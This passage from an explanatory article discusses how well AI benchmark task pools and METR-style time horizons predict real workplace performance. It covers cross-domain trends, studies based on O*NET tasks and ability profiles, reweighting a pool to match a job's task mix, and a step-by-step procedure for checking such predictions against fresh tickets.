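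Subject to that caution, time horizons differed greatly in length across domains but less in how fast they grew. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter and about two years behind, but grew at a similar pace. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

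This is good evidence that METR's own trend is not specific to its 170 original tasks. It is weaker evidence about work in general, because METR could only use benchmarks that already existed and had public scores for many AIs. METR notes that people may build benchmarks mainly in domains where they expect progress soon. It also points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either.

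Epoch AI argues that time horizons are so specific to a domain that they are a poor guide to automation elsewhere. A similar analysis of chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. That calculation depends on a speculative link between chess ratings and time, but it shows how misleading a horizon can be outside its own domain. At the other extreme, Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

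Epoch AI adds that real tasks depend on context. An AI can write a good email, but to answer one about a possible job, it has to know whether the person it is writing for is interested and when they are free. To reply to a message about last week's conversation, it has to know what was said. A benchmark that supplies all this context in its instructions leaves out the work of gathering it.

### When longer tasks aren't harder

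For some kinds of work, a time horizon may not be a sensible measure. On Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on those of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR suspected that long videos might just contain more irrelevant footage, so it ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark that records how much of each video is relevant. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the result was compatible with no effect.

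METR thinks this is because a question about a long video doesn't need many more steps than one about a short video. It left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half of the AIs, doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28. This rule is sensible for calculating horizons, but it limits the comparison to domains where the method works, so their similar trends can't show that the method works everywhere.

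Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues tested this on a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). They started from O\*NET, the U.S. Department of Labor's catalog of the tasks that make up each occupation, which is close to the list that METR lacked. They collected 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks and had five of 41 language models attempt each one. People with experience of the work then judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits.

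The models met this minimum standard 60% of the time, and their success hardly depended on how long a task takes people. A tenfold increase in that time lowered the success rate from 60% to about 53%. With METR's average slope, it would have fallen to 17%. By the rule METR applies to other benchmarks, this relation is much too weak to give a meaningful time horizon.

The fitted curves show what happens if one calculates horizons anyway.

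| Standard the answer has to meet | Average success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 60.0% | about 100 hours |
| As good as an average worker's | 49.7% | about 2.6 hours |
| Better than an average worker's | 27.0% | about 0.2 seconds |

The success rates are informative, but the horizons are extremely sensitive to the standard. The same problem affects doubling times. Mertens and colleagues report that the task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend. Yet success rates rose by only eight to ten percentage points a year. With METR's average slope, an AI whose horizon doubled every 2.7 months would go from 60% to about 96% in a year.

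Average success also differed by occupation, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. Success fell significantly with task length in about half of the job families and showed no clear relation to length in the others. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a curve from one kind of work can't be applied to another.

Differences in method may explain part of the contrast with METR. Raters estimated the task times themselves, and random errors in those times make a curve look flatter. They also judged written answers, whereas METR's AIs have to operate a computer through many steps, any of which can go wrong. A plausible answer to a ten-hour task may be easier to produce than a working program that takes ten hours to write.

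Even tasks drawn from a national list can leave out part of an occupation's work. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to screen the O\*NET tasks and kept those for which it predicted that a language model would save at least 10% of the time needed. If the screen kept half of an occupation's tasks, a model that succeeded at 60% of those would have been shown to do only 30% of the full set, and the other half would be untested.

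### Reweighting a pool

When a pool contains the right kinds of task in the wrong proportions, researchers can correct for it. They calculate the success rate for each kind separately and then average the rates using the proportions in the target population:

expected success = Σ (share of the target × success rate)

Suppose an AI passes 70% of tidy tasks and 20% of messy ones. Tidy tasks make up 80% of the pool but only 30% of the job.

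| | Tidy tasks | Messy tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Job | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.35 |

The AI's results are the same in both rows. Without the correction, an employer would expect it to succeed on 60% of the job's tasks instead of 35%. The mix of tasks also affects the trend. If the next AI passes 90% of tidy tasks but does no better on messy ones, its overall success rate rises by 16 percentage points in the pool but only six in the job.

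The weight given to each type of task has to depend on whether the question is about the number of tasks or the hours of work. If 30% of a job's tasks are tidy and the rest are messy and take three times as long, tidy tasks account for only 12.5% of the hours. Weighting by hours instead of by number of tasks then lowers the expected success rate from 35% to 26%.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less certain, because the result then depends heavily on kinds of task that are rare in the pool. With 80 tidy tasks and 20 messy ones, and results that are independent between tasks, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points for the pool's own mix and 6.4 for the job's mix. Another 80 tidy tasks would hardly reduce the second figure, so it would be more useful to build messy tasks next.

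Reweighting tasks can't correct for a kind of work that the pool lacks. Suppose a fifth of the job consists of negotiating with customers, which the pool doesn't test, and the rest has the mix in the table. The AI's success rate on the whole job could be anywhere from 28%, if it always fails at negotiating, to 48%, if it always succeeds. Adding more tasks of the existing kinds can't narrow that range. METR's pool likewise lacks tasks that involve other people and tasks that score above 8 for messiness.

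A broad category can hide the same gap. If tasks labelled "messy" score 4 to 8 in the pool but 9 to 15 in the job, success on the pool's messy tasks may be a poor guide to success on the job's. Dividing tasks by both messiness and length would help, but METR's pool has so few short, messy tasks that some combinations would be nearly empty.

### Matching test items to jobs

For most jobs, nobody has a set of real tasks from which to calculate the shares. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) therefore compare jobs and tests by the abilities they require. They had two language models rate nearly 20,000 items from 22 benchmarks on how much each item demands of 18 abilities, such as planning, memory and understanding other people. Ratings run from 0, for an ability the item doesn't need, to 5, for a level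 that few people have. A statistical model then estimates an AI's level on each ability from the items it passes and fails.

410 employees in six job domains chose the five most important activities in their work. For each activity, they picked the five abilities that mattered most and divided 100 points among them. An AI's suitability for the activity is an average of its estimated abilities, weighted by those points. Employees therefore judged only their own work, which they know well, and didn't have to make predictions about AI, which quickly go out of date.

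The method reveals gaps in coverage. The two language models' ratings didn't agree on which items required attention and self-control, or on which required remembering to do something later, so Prunty and colleagues dropped both abilities. They merged the remaining 16 into eight, because difficult items tend to require several abilities at once and the results couldn't separate them. No item reached level 5 on any of the eight, and at most 7% of the items that required an ability reached level 4. An employer whose work depends on remembering commitments or on exceptional planning would learn little from these benchmarks, however many points the employees gave those abilities.

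The scores are also only comparative. The points show how much an ability matters for an activity, not what level of ability the activity requires, so a high score doesn't mean an AI will succeed. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the method to choose what to try first, and say it doesn't replace a pilot.

### A procedure for judging a pool

Suppose a company wants to know how many tickets in its software team's log an AI could complete without help. It has results from a public task pool like the one in the reweighting example, with 80 tidy tasks and 20 messy ones. The company could take the following steps to check how far it can rely on those results.

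1. State the target. The company decides which team and period it means, whether to count tickets or hours, and what counts as success. The log then serves as the list to draw from.
2. Check each task's origin. Besides who wrote a task and who has seen it, the company needs to know why the builders chose it and what they rejected. If they dropped everything a program couldn't score, the pool may lack a large part of the log.
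3. Look at the results by suite, and within each suite by length and kind of task, with the number of tasks in each group. An impressive total can hide a thin group where it matters most, such as the 14 tasks of one to four hours that *How to game the METR plot* counted in METR's original pool.
4. Refit the results without each suite in turn. If the answer changes a lot, the company should find out what kind of work that suite contributed and whether the log contains any of it.
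5. Reweight to the target. The company sorts a random sample of old tickets into the same groups as the pool and uses their shares as weights. For any kind of ticket that the pool lacks, it reports a range.
6. Test the prediction on fresh tickets. The company writes down its prediction first, then draws new tickets at random, including those that are hard to grade.

The last step is the most important, because it can reveal differences that the categories don't cover. METR's experiment with five issues from its own code repository was a small test of this kind. It also showed that the choice of graders matters. When different maintainers of the code graded the same solutions, their scores had correlations of 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for outside contractors. The maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes per solution, and the contractors took eight.

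The test can be small. If the reweighted prediction is 35%, the AI should complete about 17 or 18 of 50 new tickets. Allowing for chance in both the tickets and the original pool, any result from 9 to 26 would be consistent with the prediction. The pool's unweighted 60% would imply about 30. If the AI completes only four, the log probably contains a kind of difficulty that the pool lacks, and the company can look for it in the failed tickets.
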